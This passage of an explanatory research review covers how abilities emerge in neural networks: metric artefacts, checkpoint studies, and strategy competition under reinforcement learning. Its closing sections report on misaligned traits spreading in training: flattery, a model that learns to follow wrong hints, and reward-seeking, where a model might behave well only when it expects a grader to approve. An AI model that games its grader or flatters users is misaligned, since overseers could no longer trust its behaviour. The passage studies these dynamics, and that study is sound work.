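Singh and colleagues set μ and α to 0.1. If each correct list has a size of 1 and each error starts at about 1, the loss before any learning is (1 + 0.1) × 1 = 1.1. With in-context learning alone, it is (0 + 0.1) × 1 = 0.1. With the hybrid alone, it is (1 + 0.1) × 0 = 0. The hybrid is therefore better in the long run, but in-context learning removes most of the loss. In-context learning also arrives first, because the researchers gave list a 20 numbers and list d 160, and longer lists take longer to learn.

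The handover can then happen gradually. If a is complete and d is half its final size, L₂ is 0.25 and the loss is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is lower than with in-context learning alone. If d grew to its full size while a stayed complete, the penalty would bring the loss back to 0.1. The loss can fall below 0.05 only if a shrinks as d grows, and training continues to shrink a and grow d until a is gone.

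The model also led to two findings about real networks. In the simulation, the hybrid briefly got worse when in-context learning was nearly complete, and when Singh and colleagues looked again at their transformer, they found the same small setback. The model implies that in-context learning should last if it has no handicap (μ = 0). The researchers tried to remove the handicap by making the earlier image identical to the query, which made it easier to match. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and one with 12 layers. The result for the larger network is weaker because in-context learning faded so slowly there that it hadn't fully disappeared even without the change.

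### Which method comes first

The order of events in that experiment isn't universal. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analysed a similar two-layer transformer in which memorised associations come first and delay in-context learning. Once the network has memorised the usual partner of each common word, it makes hardly any errors on questions that those associations answer, so these questions stop contributing to in-context learning. The share of the training signal that remains is

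f_r + (1 − f_r) × f_v

where f_r is the share of questions about words too rare to memorise, and f_v is how often a common word appears with an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Repeating the relevant example within the input has the opposite effect and strengthens the signal roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions.

Knowing how often a skill would be useful is not enough to forecast when a network will acquire it. In this example, in-context learning would help with every question, but once memorisation is in place, only 19% of the questions still train in-context learning. A forecaster would need to know how often the new method helps where the network's existing methods fail.

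A three-layer version of the network can build the in-context mechanism in three ways. Musat and colleagues found that the random starting weights determine which one it uses, so small differences in those weights can produce a different mechanism even when the task and training data are the same. Two of the three share a component and support each other, while the third competes with both.

In some other small transformers, attention heads compete at first and later divide the work between them. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), all the heads first focus on the same most useful positions and later specialise in different ones. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) describes two heads that at first handle overlapping ranges of numbers and then split the range between them. The results in *Distinct mechanisms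 underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) fit the overlapping-strategies picture less well, because at any point in training, one of four known methods, two based on memorising and two on generalising, was enough to describe the network's behaviour well.

### Sudden switches in people and networks

The last experiment compares networks directly with people. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, showed 99 people clouds of moving, coloured dots and asked them to press one of two keys. At first only the direction of movement determined the right key, and on some trials the movement was very hard to see. Partway through, without any announcement, the colour also began to indicate the answer. Colour was easy to see, so anyone who noticed the link could do much better on the hard trials.

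Löwe and colleagues counted a switch as sudden if a person's accuracy rose more steeply than that of anyone in a control group for whom colour never became useful. By this measure, 49 of the 99 people switched suddenly, after an average of 130 trials. The researchers then trained 99 very simple networks on the same task, and 46 of them switched suddenly, after an average of 175 trials.

The networks learned by small adjustments throughout. Each one multiplied its colour input by two numbers, a weight and a gate, and did the same for movement. A penalty pushed the gates towards zero. While colour was useless, its gate stayed close to zero, but random noise in training could still change its weight. Before colour became useful, the colour weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others.

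A large weight matters because the push that opens the gate is proportional to it. The typical colour input was 0.22, so if the network's error is 0.5, the push is 0.22 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.132 with the larger weight (1.2) and 0.044 with the smaller one (0.4). The penalty pushes the gate closed with a force of 0.07, so on such a trial the gate opens only with the larger weight. Once it starts to open, the weight and the gate reinforce each other and the change accelerates. When the researchers gave new networks the larger weights from the start, the share that made a sudden switch rose from 46.5% to 70.7%.

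Löwe and colleagues call what the weights contain "silent knowledge". That description is generous, because noise produced them at a time when colour predicted nothing. The weights made a network readier to learn about colour, but it had not yet learned the rule.

The close match between 46 networks and 49 people is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it depended on the networks' settings. Anywhere from none to all of the networks switched, depending on the amount of noise. The penalty's strength affected both how many switched and how long they took, and the researchers had chosen the learning rate to match people's average speed. Networks with a different penalty, or none, did not reproduce the human pattern of long delays and only some learners switching. Like McClelland's balance-scale network, these networks show that gradual training can produce sudden changes in behaviour,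 but not that people change in the same way.

### From small networks to large ones

Some of these results differ even among small networks. When Löwe and colleagues added a hidden layer of 48 units, the share of networks that suddenly switched fell to 18.2%. Musat and colleagues' proofs assume, among other things, that parts of the network stay fixed during training. Frontier models have many more layers and learn from text that no researcher designed.

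In multitask sparse parity, an artificial task, a network has either solved a subtask, with a loss near zero, or not, so the losses form two clusters. Michaud and colleagues found no such clusters in the Pythia language models' losses on individual tokens. Polygenic tokens, whose prediction depends on several skills, could explain the difference.

Measuring hidden progress is also harder without a known solution. Naidu and colleagues knew to look for a carry bit because the standard algorithm for addition uses one. Someone measuring hidden progress toward writing exploits would first have to guess which intermediate results matter, and a model might use others.

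Small networks are most useful for ruling out general claims, because one clear counterexample is enough. For example, the fading of in-context learning refutes the idea that a network always keeps a method it has acquired. Finding out how often large models lose a method requires measurements on those models.

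## Language models across sizes and checkpoints

Researchers have no known solution to look for in a large language model, so they have to infer how it developed an ability by studying test scores, saved checkpoints and the model's internal activity. Most early claims of sudden emergence relied on test scores alone, and the scoring method can itself produce a jump.

### Jumps produced by the scoring

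Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every step right to complete it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the model completes the task 1% of the time (0.8^20). As the reliability of each step rises to 90%, 95% and 99%, the completion rate rises to 12%, 36% and 82%, while the average number of failed steps falls from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that reported emergent abilities mostly arise in this way. They assume that the loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as models grow. If ℓ uses natural logarithms, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ), and an answer of L tokens is completely right with a probability of about

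accuracy ≈ e^(−L × ℓ)

Halving the loss therefore takes the square root of the accuracy, so 1% becomes 10% and 10% becomes 32%. The formula treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge they aren't, but its curves look much like the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using four sizes of GPT-3 that added two four-digit numbers and multiplied two two-digit numbers. When the whole answer had to be right, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly. When the same answers were scored by roughly how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. On a longer test, which can detect success rates too low for a short test to pick up, even the smallest model did better than chance.

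Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Two all-or-nothing scores, one for multiple-choice questions and one for exact matches, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

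Part of this analysis depends on the choice of threshold. In one count, Schaeffer and colleagues classed an ability as emergent only if a measure of its abruptness exceeded 100, which the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes as very strict. Counting wrong digits is also a questionable way to score arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724, a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

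The metric argument weakens the case for sudden acquisition, but it isn't evidence for overlapping strategies. A model's reliability on each step of a task is an average, and it could rise smoothly either because the model is acquiring many small skills one by one or because it is using a better method more often. For an exploit, the all-or-nothing score is still the one that matters.

### When a smooth score hides a change

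Michaud's reply is about multiple-choice tests, where the probability that a model gives to the right option can rise smoothly, but the probabilities of the wrong options rise with it at first. The gap between the right option and the others widens only later.

Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 1%, because it hasn't learned that the answer should be a letter. A medium-sized model gives each letter 24%. A large model gives the right letter 70% and the others 9% each. The loss on the right letter falls from 6.6 bits to 2.1 and then to 0.5, so most of the improvement comes before the model can tell which letter is right. But the right letter's share of the total probability on the four letters stays at 25% for the small and medium-sized models, then rises to 72% for the large one.

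A smooth curve for the right answer can therefore combine two abilities, one for the format of the test and one for its content. That doesn't mean the content ability arrives in a single step. To find out whether it does, a tester would also need to look at the wrong options.

Some jumps also remain under a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams by accuracy, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a small model's output, including vocabulary and word length. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes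 that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that it is an open question which of the others reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

### Single tokens and repeated training runs

Following a single prediction avoids the problem of averages. Michaud and colleagues did this for the Pythia models and found that the loss dropped sharply at one model size on some tokens, declined gradually on others, and was higher for larger models on still others.

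The gradual curves could belong to polygenic tokens, which depend on several skills. The reversed curves are harder to reconcile with the original theory, in which a larger network has all the skills of a smaller one plus others. If methods compete, a generally better method could displace one that happened to work on a particular token. But with only one run per size, some of the reversals and some of the sharp drops may be due to chance.

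Averaging over more runs makes such drops look more gradual, as one would expect if each run drops at a different point. For example, if three runs in ten can predict a token at one model size, six in ten at the next and nine in ten at the one after, the average success rate rises by 30 percentage points at each step, even though each individual run goes directly from failing to succeeding.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, the model saw a string of tokens and then the same string without its last token, which it had to supply. All ten runs learned to do this at each of the two largest sizes, while some runs of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average,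 but runs of the same size learned it at very different times.

Within a training run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the cause. However, most of the checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, or about two billion tokens, and a lot of gradual learning could have happened between them.

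To find what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. These patterns determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The earlier checkpoint then recovered most of the later one's performance. Apparently, most of what the task required was already in place, and the model mainly lacked attention to the right tokens. Like the quiet features in small networks, this result suggests that a skill can develop gradually even if it starts to work abruptly.

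The jumps also came at different times for different examples of the same task. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that one part of the model may do the copying while others control when it is used, and that the model may learn these at different rates. In the 410-million-parameter models, different examples relied partly on the same heads. Two examples shared on average 23% of the heads that mattered most for either one, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This is similar to a child who has discovered the min strategy but uses it only on some sums.

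These results support abrupt learning but not the rest of the original discrete-skill theory. If every network learned the same skills in the same order, the timing shouldn't depend so much on the random starting weights. However, Wang, Yang and colleagues found drops at similar times in separate runs, so the amount of variation may depend on the token. A skill's usefulness alone also doesn't determine when it is learned, as Musat and colleagues also found. In artificial tasks, Baherwani and colleagues found that a model took much longer to learn the same simple rule when it had to find the relevant items in a longer sequence. The delay almost vanished when they pushed the model's attention towards the right items.

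All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Copying a string is much more likely than writing an exploit to depend on a few attention patterns.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss

Baherwani and colleagues chose their tasks in advance. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt changes without deciding beforehand which skills to test. Their method, called POLCA, divides the movement of a model's parameters into separate directions and estimates how much each one changed the loss on a single token:

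contribution ≈ slope of the token's loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

They add a correction for curvature. Suppose training moves the parameters by 0.1 in each of two directions, and the slope of a token's loss is −2 in one and +1.5 in the other. The contributions are −0.20 and +0.15, so the token's loss falls by only 0.05, much less than either contribution.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. They grouped the digits of the answers by the shape of their loss curves and compared the groups with the skills each digit required. With ordinary loss curves, the groups reflected the position of the digit but not whether the model had to carry a 1. At most 51% of the digits in any group required carrying. With POLCA, one group reached 97%, so its curves showed when the model learned to carry, which the ordinary curves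 had not.

A 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia gave similar results for grammar. The curves for groups of tokens, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, changed suddenly in particular directions while the ordinary loss remained smooth.

Kangaslahti and colleagues conclude that such breakthroughs point to concepts that a model either knows or doesn't know. Their measurements don't justify a conclusion this strong. They date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a moment. They also removed tokens whose loss had increased along the direction they were studying, almost half the tokens in the arithmetic experiment. This makes sense for finding what the model learned in that direction, but it leaves out cases where learning one thing made another worse.

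Some of those cases are visible in the Wikipedia model. Along one direction, when the loss fell for noun phrases that rename something, as in "my neighbour, a doctor", it rose for similar phrases in lists, and vice versa. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that such oscillations come from skills that compete because they help with different text. Their study offers some support for both pictures, because it found abrupt changes under a smooth average as well as changes that improved one kind of prediction while worsening another.

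### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

If training runs vary widely, testing a single model of each size reveals little about what models of that size can do. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, with some runs generalising well to the longer numbers and others poorly.

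The average score is then

average = P × S + (1 − P) × F

where P is the share of runs that succeed, S is their average score, and F is the average score of the runs that fail. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%. If P rises from 40% to 60% between one size and the next, the average rises from 39% to 56%. But the most common result jumps from 5% to 90%.

A developer who trains one model of each size can't measure P. In this example, the developer has a 36% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like emergence, and a 16% chance of seeing the reverse, which looks like the larger model lost the ability.

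Zhao and colleagues found that some models are too small to add the longer numbers. Models with one layer always failed, however wide they were, although they added numbers of the usual length perfectly. Successful runs first appeared at three layers. Above that minimum, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and the typical run began to succeed only at a larger size. A jump in a conventional scaling graph can therefore appear at a size well above the smallest one at which the ability is possible.

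They also tested larger models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training these from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they randomised the final attention layer and the output layer 80 times and continued training each copy. The training text was mostly news, with some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. When they made up 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or above. Once the share exceeded 20%, every copy scored roughly 25% or more, as every copy of the larger model already did at a 10% share.

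Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The two clusters therefore differ mainly in whether the model had relearned to answer with a letter, which is the format problem in Michaud's reply. A better prompt or a little extra training might move a model from one cluster to the other. But the clusters also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure, so they were not just a product of the scoring. Across the same kind of runs, values of the ordinary training loss were distributed in a single smooth peak.

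### Two clusters are not a mixture of methods

An average success rate of 70% can come from ten models, seven that always succeed and three that always fail, or from ten models that each succeed 70% of the time. Only the second case would be expected if each model mixed a good method with a bad one. A model with a 70% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, while a model that always fails has no chance.

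Zhao and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment, which trained small models to turn English statements into questions. A model could use the grammatical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or a simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules turn "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?". But for "The dog that can swim will bark", the grammatical rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the simpler one gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?". The training questions fitted both rules. On test sentences where the rules gave different questions, a model would score 100% if it always used the grammatical rule and 0% if it always used the simpler one.

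Most runs of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Each of these runs had settled on a rule. The three-layer models scored around 70%, with few runs at 100%, so they applied the rules inconsistently.

The smaller models look more like Siegler's children, and the larger ones more like learners in the discrete-skill picture. But 70% is a score over many sentences, so a model could get it by choosing between rules at random, or by always using one rule for certain sentences and the other for the rest. Zhao and colleagues think the three-layer models lacked the capacity to learn either rule properly, in which case they may not have had two complete methods.

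Two clusters at the end of training also don't show how the runs got there. A run that finishes at 100% might have used both rules for a long time while one gradually displaced the other, as happened in Singh and colleagues' network. Zhao and colleagues suggest that clusters form because abilities compete for limited capacity and the random initialization influences which one wins. As with children's scores on the balance scale, one has to follow individual learners to find out whether they changed suddenly.

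### Tracking facts and beliefs across checkpoints

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed individual models in this way. They studied *mentalizing*, or reasoning about what others believe, with a test adapted from research on children. In one passage, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the model should favour the garage. In other versions David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is the fridge.

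They used 192 such passages and two families of openly available models. The Pythia models stayed at chance throughout training, even with 12 billion parameters. The Olmo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose above chance late in pretraining, but the one with 1 billion did not. Olmo 2 had trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for Pythia. A model therefore seemed to need both size and data to rise above chance, which is compatible with either discrete steps or overlapping, competing strategies.

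The researchers also tested *situation modeling*, the ability to report basic facts such as where the wine was at the start and at the end. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this ability generally improved earlier than reasoning about beliefs and reached a higher level. Rivière and colleagues cite a separate study of Olmo 2, by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, in which the model became competent at grammar much earlier than at the belief test. Minniti and colleagues also cite work on checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

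The curves for facts mostly look gradual, though some errors persist. The curves for beliefs include sudden changes, but these don't look like the arrival of a single skill. Late in pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly got better at passages in which David had not seen the move and the last sentence did not mention his thoughts. At the same time, it suddenly got worse at passages in which he had seen the move and the last sentence said "David thinks". A model that had just learned to track beliefs should have improved on both kinds, or at least not got worse at the second, which is easier. A stronger tendency to name the original location would explain both changes, because that location is right in the first kind of passage and wrong in the second.

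The scoring may exaggerate these swings, since an answer switches from wrong to right as soon as the correct location becomes slightly more probable than the other. Scoring doesn't fully explain them, because the underlying probabilities also shifted suddenly. But the researchers sampled checkpoints at roughly logarithmic intervals, so the gaps between checkpoints were widest late in training, when the swings occurred. With more checkpoints, the change might look like a steep slope rather than a step.

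Further tests showed that the ability was fragile. When a passage ended with "Marta thinks", the model favoured the original location even though Marta had moved the object herself. It made this kind of error more often when David had not seen the move, as if his belief had affected its answer about Marta's. It could usually identify who had moved the object to its final location, but not who had put it in its original one.

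Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have "overlapping sensitivities" rather than one unified ability to reason about beliefs. The word "thinks", the facts of the scene and David's knowledge all seem to influence the answer, sometimes in opposite directions. This is closer to overlapping strategies than to a single quantum. However, the study measured only the model's answers, which cannot show whether separate methods produced them, and all its passages came from 12 templates.

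Training after pretraining changed the balance again. The 13-billion-parameter model became markedly more accurate on passages in which David had a false belief and the text did not say "thinks", but its accuracy hardly changed on passages that did say "thinks".

### Several routes to the same sum

Researchers can look for separate methods more directly by examining a model's internal activity, and arithmetic is a convenient case because the right answer is known. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that language models solve simple problems with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general procedure. Individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers and promote answers that fit. One neuron might promote results in a certain range, while another might promote results with a certain ending. No single neuron computes the sum, but the right answer gets support from many neurons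 at once.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly split addition between two pathways. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Its explanation didn't match the method it had used, as with the children who used a shortcut but said they had added and subtracted.

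These findings count against the idea that addition is one indivisible skill. They don't rule out smaller quanta, since a model could learn each heuristic in a single step. The pathways also aren't strategies in Siegler's sense, because they work together on the same answer. A child who counts on one trial and remembers the answer on the next is using two methods that can each produce an answer alone. Researchers looking for competing strategies would have to show that a model relies on different pathways when it repeats the same sum, and that the share of attempts using each pathway changes between checkpoints.

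Pathways that work together can still produce a steep rise in the score. A model that could only narrow a sum down to ten consecutive numbers would guess correctly about 10% of the time. If it also learned to compute the last digit reliably, it would score close to 100%. GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition, from 8% to 80%, was similar. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but the example shows how a model could score poorly with half of a method, then improve greatly by learning the other half.

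## Reinforcement learning shifts how often each strategy is used

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts rather than from other people's text, and it comes to favour the methods that have worked. The children in the arithmetic studies did the same, as did the simulation that Siegler and colleagues built to explain the children's choices. Reinforcement learning is therefore the stage of training that most resembles those studies, and the stage that the overlapping-strategies picture should describe if it describes any part of how language models improve.

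Most of the recent experiments use *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

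GRPO scores whole attempts rather than strategies, but when one strategy succeeds more often than another, the attempts that use it have higher average advantages, so its share of attempts tends to rise.

### The replicator equation

Biologists describe this kind of change with the *replicator equation*. Suppose a model has two strategies with average scores f₁ and f₂, and uses the first in a share x of its attempts. Its overall average is f̄ = x f₁ + (1 − x) f₂. If a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds that average, then

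dx/dt = x (f₁ − f̄)

Substituting for f̄ gives f₁ − f̄ = (1 − x)(f₁ − f₂). Writing s for the difference in scores, multiplied by the speed of learning,

dx/dt = s x (1 − x)

Growth is fastest when x is 50%. It is slow near 100% because few attempts are left to convert, and slow near 0% because there are few attempts to reinforce.

The equation is easiest to solve in log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)), which rise by s at every step. With s = 0.1, a strategy that starts at 0.1% of attempts takes about 47 steps to reach 10% and about 44 more to reach 90%. On a chart from 0 to 100%, the first 47 steps look like a flat line, although the log-odds rise at the same rate throughout.

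If the new strategy works half the time and the old one never does, the model's success rate is 0.05% at the start, about 0.5% after 23 steps, 5% after 47 and 45% after 91. A tester who made 100 attempts at step 23 would have a 61% chance of seeing no successes.

### Why a rare strategy may rise even more slowly

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an openly available model with 501 billion parameters, derives a version that is harder on rare strategies. Each attempt pushes on the model's parameters, so a strategy that appears in few attempts gets few pushes. If π is the strategy's share of attempts and L its log-odds,

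dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π (1 − π)

Here g is the strategy's reward advantage over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The factor of 2 comes from training both raising the better strategy and lowering the worse one; with two strategies, both effects are proportional to π(1 − π). The right-hand side would be constant in the ordinary replicator equation.

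The difference is very large for rare strategies. Suppose the constants are set so that both versions raise a strategy's log-odds by 0.1 per step when its share is 50%. Going from 10% to 90% then takes 66 steps in Reflection's version and 44 in the ordinary one. Going from 0.1% to 10% takes about 2,500 steps in Reflection's version and 47 in the ordinary one. If a run of Reflection's version took the strategy from 0.1% to 90%, a tester would see almost no sign of it for the first 97% of the steps, then see it rise from 10% to 90% in the rest.

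Real training probably doesn't follow either version exactly. Optimisers rescale the gradients, as in the Domino effect, and training on one problem can strengthen a method that another problem also requires.

### Forecasts made before training

Reflection used these equations to forecast its own training runs. Before reinforcement learning, its models learned to imitate example answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. After this stage, Reflection used a few dozen scored groups of attempts to measure how common a behaviour was and how its rewards compared with those of the alternatives. It then estimated κη from one completed run and reused that value for others.

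The largest test covered 318 runs. The forecast gains in the various components of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Forecasts based only on the best the model could already do in several attempts had a correlation of 0.46. This test concerned rewards, however, and not the shares of particular behaviours. It used a related equation:

dR/dt = κη σ_R

where R is the average reward and σ_R the standard deviation of rewards within a group. When each attempt scores 0 or 1, σ_R is 0.5 if half the attempts succeed, 0.14 if 2% do, and zero if none do. The model learns from differences between its own attempts, and once these disappear it stops improving.

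Reflection also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions, and used these predictions to redesign rewards that would have encouraged template-heavy answers and unnecessary formatting. The correct predictions were mainly about the direction of change. Someone forecasting a dangerous capability needs to predict its timing, which is harder.

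Rare behaviours are also easy to miss in the initial measurement. If a developer scores 36 groups of 16 attempts, a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of attempts has a 56% chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, the forecast for that behaviour would stay at zero.

### Traits that spread along with success

A behaviour can become more common without anyone rewarding it if it tends to occur in attempts that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection.

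Let z measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let T be the average of z over the model's outputs. Let w be an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average is

ΔT = Cov(w, z) + E[w Δz]

The first term is the covariance between w and z. It is positive when outputs with more of the trait become more probable. The second term covers cases where the same output gets a different trait score after the step, which could happen if the trait were a pattern in the model's internal activity. If the trait is visible in the text, this term is zero because the same text always gets the same score.

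Suppose 20% of outputs flatter the user, and one step multiplies their probability by w = 1.2 and that of all other outputs by w = 0.95. The average of w is still 1, and the share of flattering outputs rises from 0.20 to 0.24. This increase equals the covariance, 0.20 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.04. The replicator equation is the special case in which the trait is the use of a particular strategy and w depends only on how well each strategy scores.

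To test this on a language model, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each problem came with a hint that another person had suggested an answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then measured how often the model followed wrong hints.

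After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed nearly every wrong hint. Changing the hint had almost no effect on the answers of models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. On a problem with four options, random guessing is also right 25% of the time.

Soubki and colleagues present this as a trait that gets reinforced because it occurs alongside correct answers. It also looks like competition between two strategies, working out the answer and copying the hint. Copying earns more reward if the hint is right more often than the model's own calculation. In either case, rewarding only correct answers produced a model that gives wrong answers when someone suggests them.

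The Price equation accounted for the change in hint-following to within 0.033. In a second experiment, on 15 features of another model's internal activity, its estimates for each step had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. These close matches mainly confirm that the researchers took enough samples, because the equation is true by definition and calculating w requires the model from after the training step. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a form of accounting that can't forecast a training run without further assumptions. The second experiment came closer to a forecast when it found that features that went with high rewards at the start generally became stronger, and those that went with low rewards became weaker. Most of this change was over within three to five steps, while the model's answers continued to improve.

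One way to turn the accounting into a forecast is to replace w with something developers know in advance, such as the reward. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) did this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model of people's preferences supplies the reward. Before training, the researchers edited this reward model and calculated whether the responses that gained reward from each edit also scored well on a separate "gold" measure of quality. Between steps 20 and 30, the forecast ranking of six edits correlated at 0.89 with their ranking by actual change in quality. Where the forecast clearly differed from zero, it got the direction right in 19 of 25 cases. Some effects reversed later in training, but those of three realistic upgrades to the reward model did not.

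These reversals are unsurprising because a covariance measured before training describes the mix of attempts at that moment. As training changes the mix, a trait that was correlated with success may stop being so.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aim to replace verbal arguments about whether training encourages misaligned behaviour with measurements that both sides can check.

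### Choosing the right method for each problem

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave the same further training to models that were equally accurate but had different numbers of methods. This is very close to the experiment that the research on children suggests.

The task was arithmetic with eleven numbers under unfamiliar names, so that the model couldn't rely on the mathematics it already knew. In *evaluation* problems, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In *inversion* problems, it gets the operations and the result and must find the starting number. The model can reason forward from the start or backward from the end. Either method can in principle solve both kinds of problem, but forward reasoning is much easier for evaluation and backward reasoning is much easier for inversion.

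Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked solutions with two to five steps. One version was trained only on forward reasoning, one only on backward reasoning, and the third on a random mixture. All three scored about 80% overall. The first two solved nearly all the problems that suited their method and about 55–65% of the others. The third used either method more or less at random, regardless of the problem.

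Reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps separated them:

| Methods in the worked solutions | Score before, on 2–5 steps | Score after, on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The model with both methods learned to reason forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. It also got somewhat better at carrying out each method, but most of the gain came from matching the method to the problem.

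This is strong evidence that a model's score alone can't show how much the model will gain from further training, and that its range of methods matters. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose that range, repeated each experiment three times, and got the same result every time. But the task is artificial, and they had taught the model exactly the two methods it needed.

The result also shows where the simple replicator equation can mislead. When half the problems were of each kind, the model used forward reasoning on about half of them both before and after training. Counting methods alone would have shown no change, even though accuracy had risen sharply. The equation must track forward reasoning's share separately for each kind of problem, since it approaches 100% on one and zero on the other. Children similarly vary their strategy by problem, using the min strategy for 9 + 1 but counting from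 one for 5 + 5.

When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, forward reasoning rose to about 90% of attempts. The model was still choosing the method to suit the problem, though a tester might conclude that it had developed a general preference for forward reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that a similar process could explain why reasoning models so often start to backtrack and check their work during reinforcement learning.

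### A strategy that works almost everywhere

Some strategies are useful for only one kind of problem, but a model can work out what the grader will reward, and then do that, on any task. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It worries them because a model that pursues reward for its own sake might behave well only where it expects a grader to approve.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show when reward-seeking would become dominant. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. Each specialised method gets about 100 updates if there are 10 kinds of task, but only about 10 if there are 100 kinds. Reward-seeking could be reinforced by all 1,000 updates in both cases, so more varied training favours it. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out rarer, provided the training is varied enough. The Trait Selection Decomposition framework makes the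 same prediction for strategies that work across environments.

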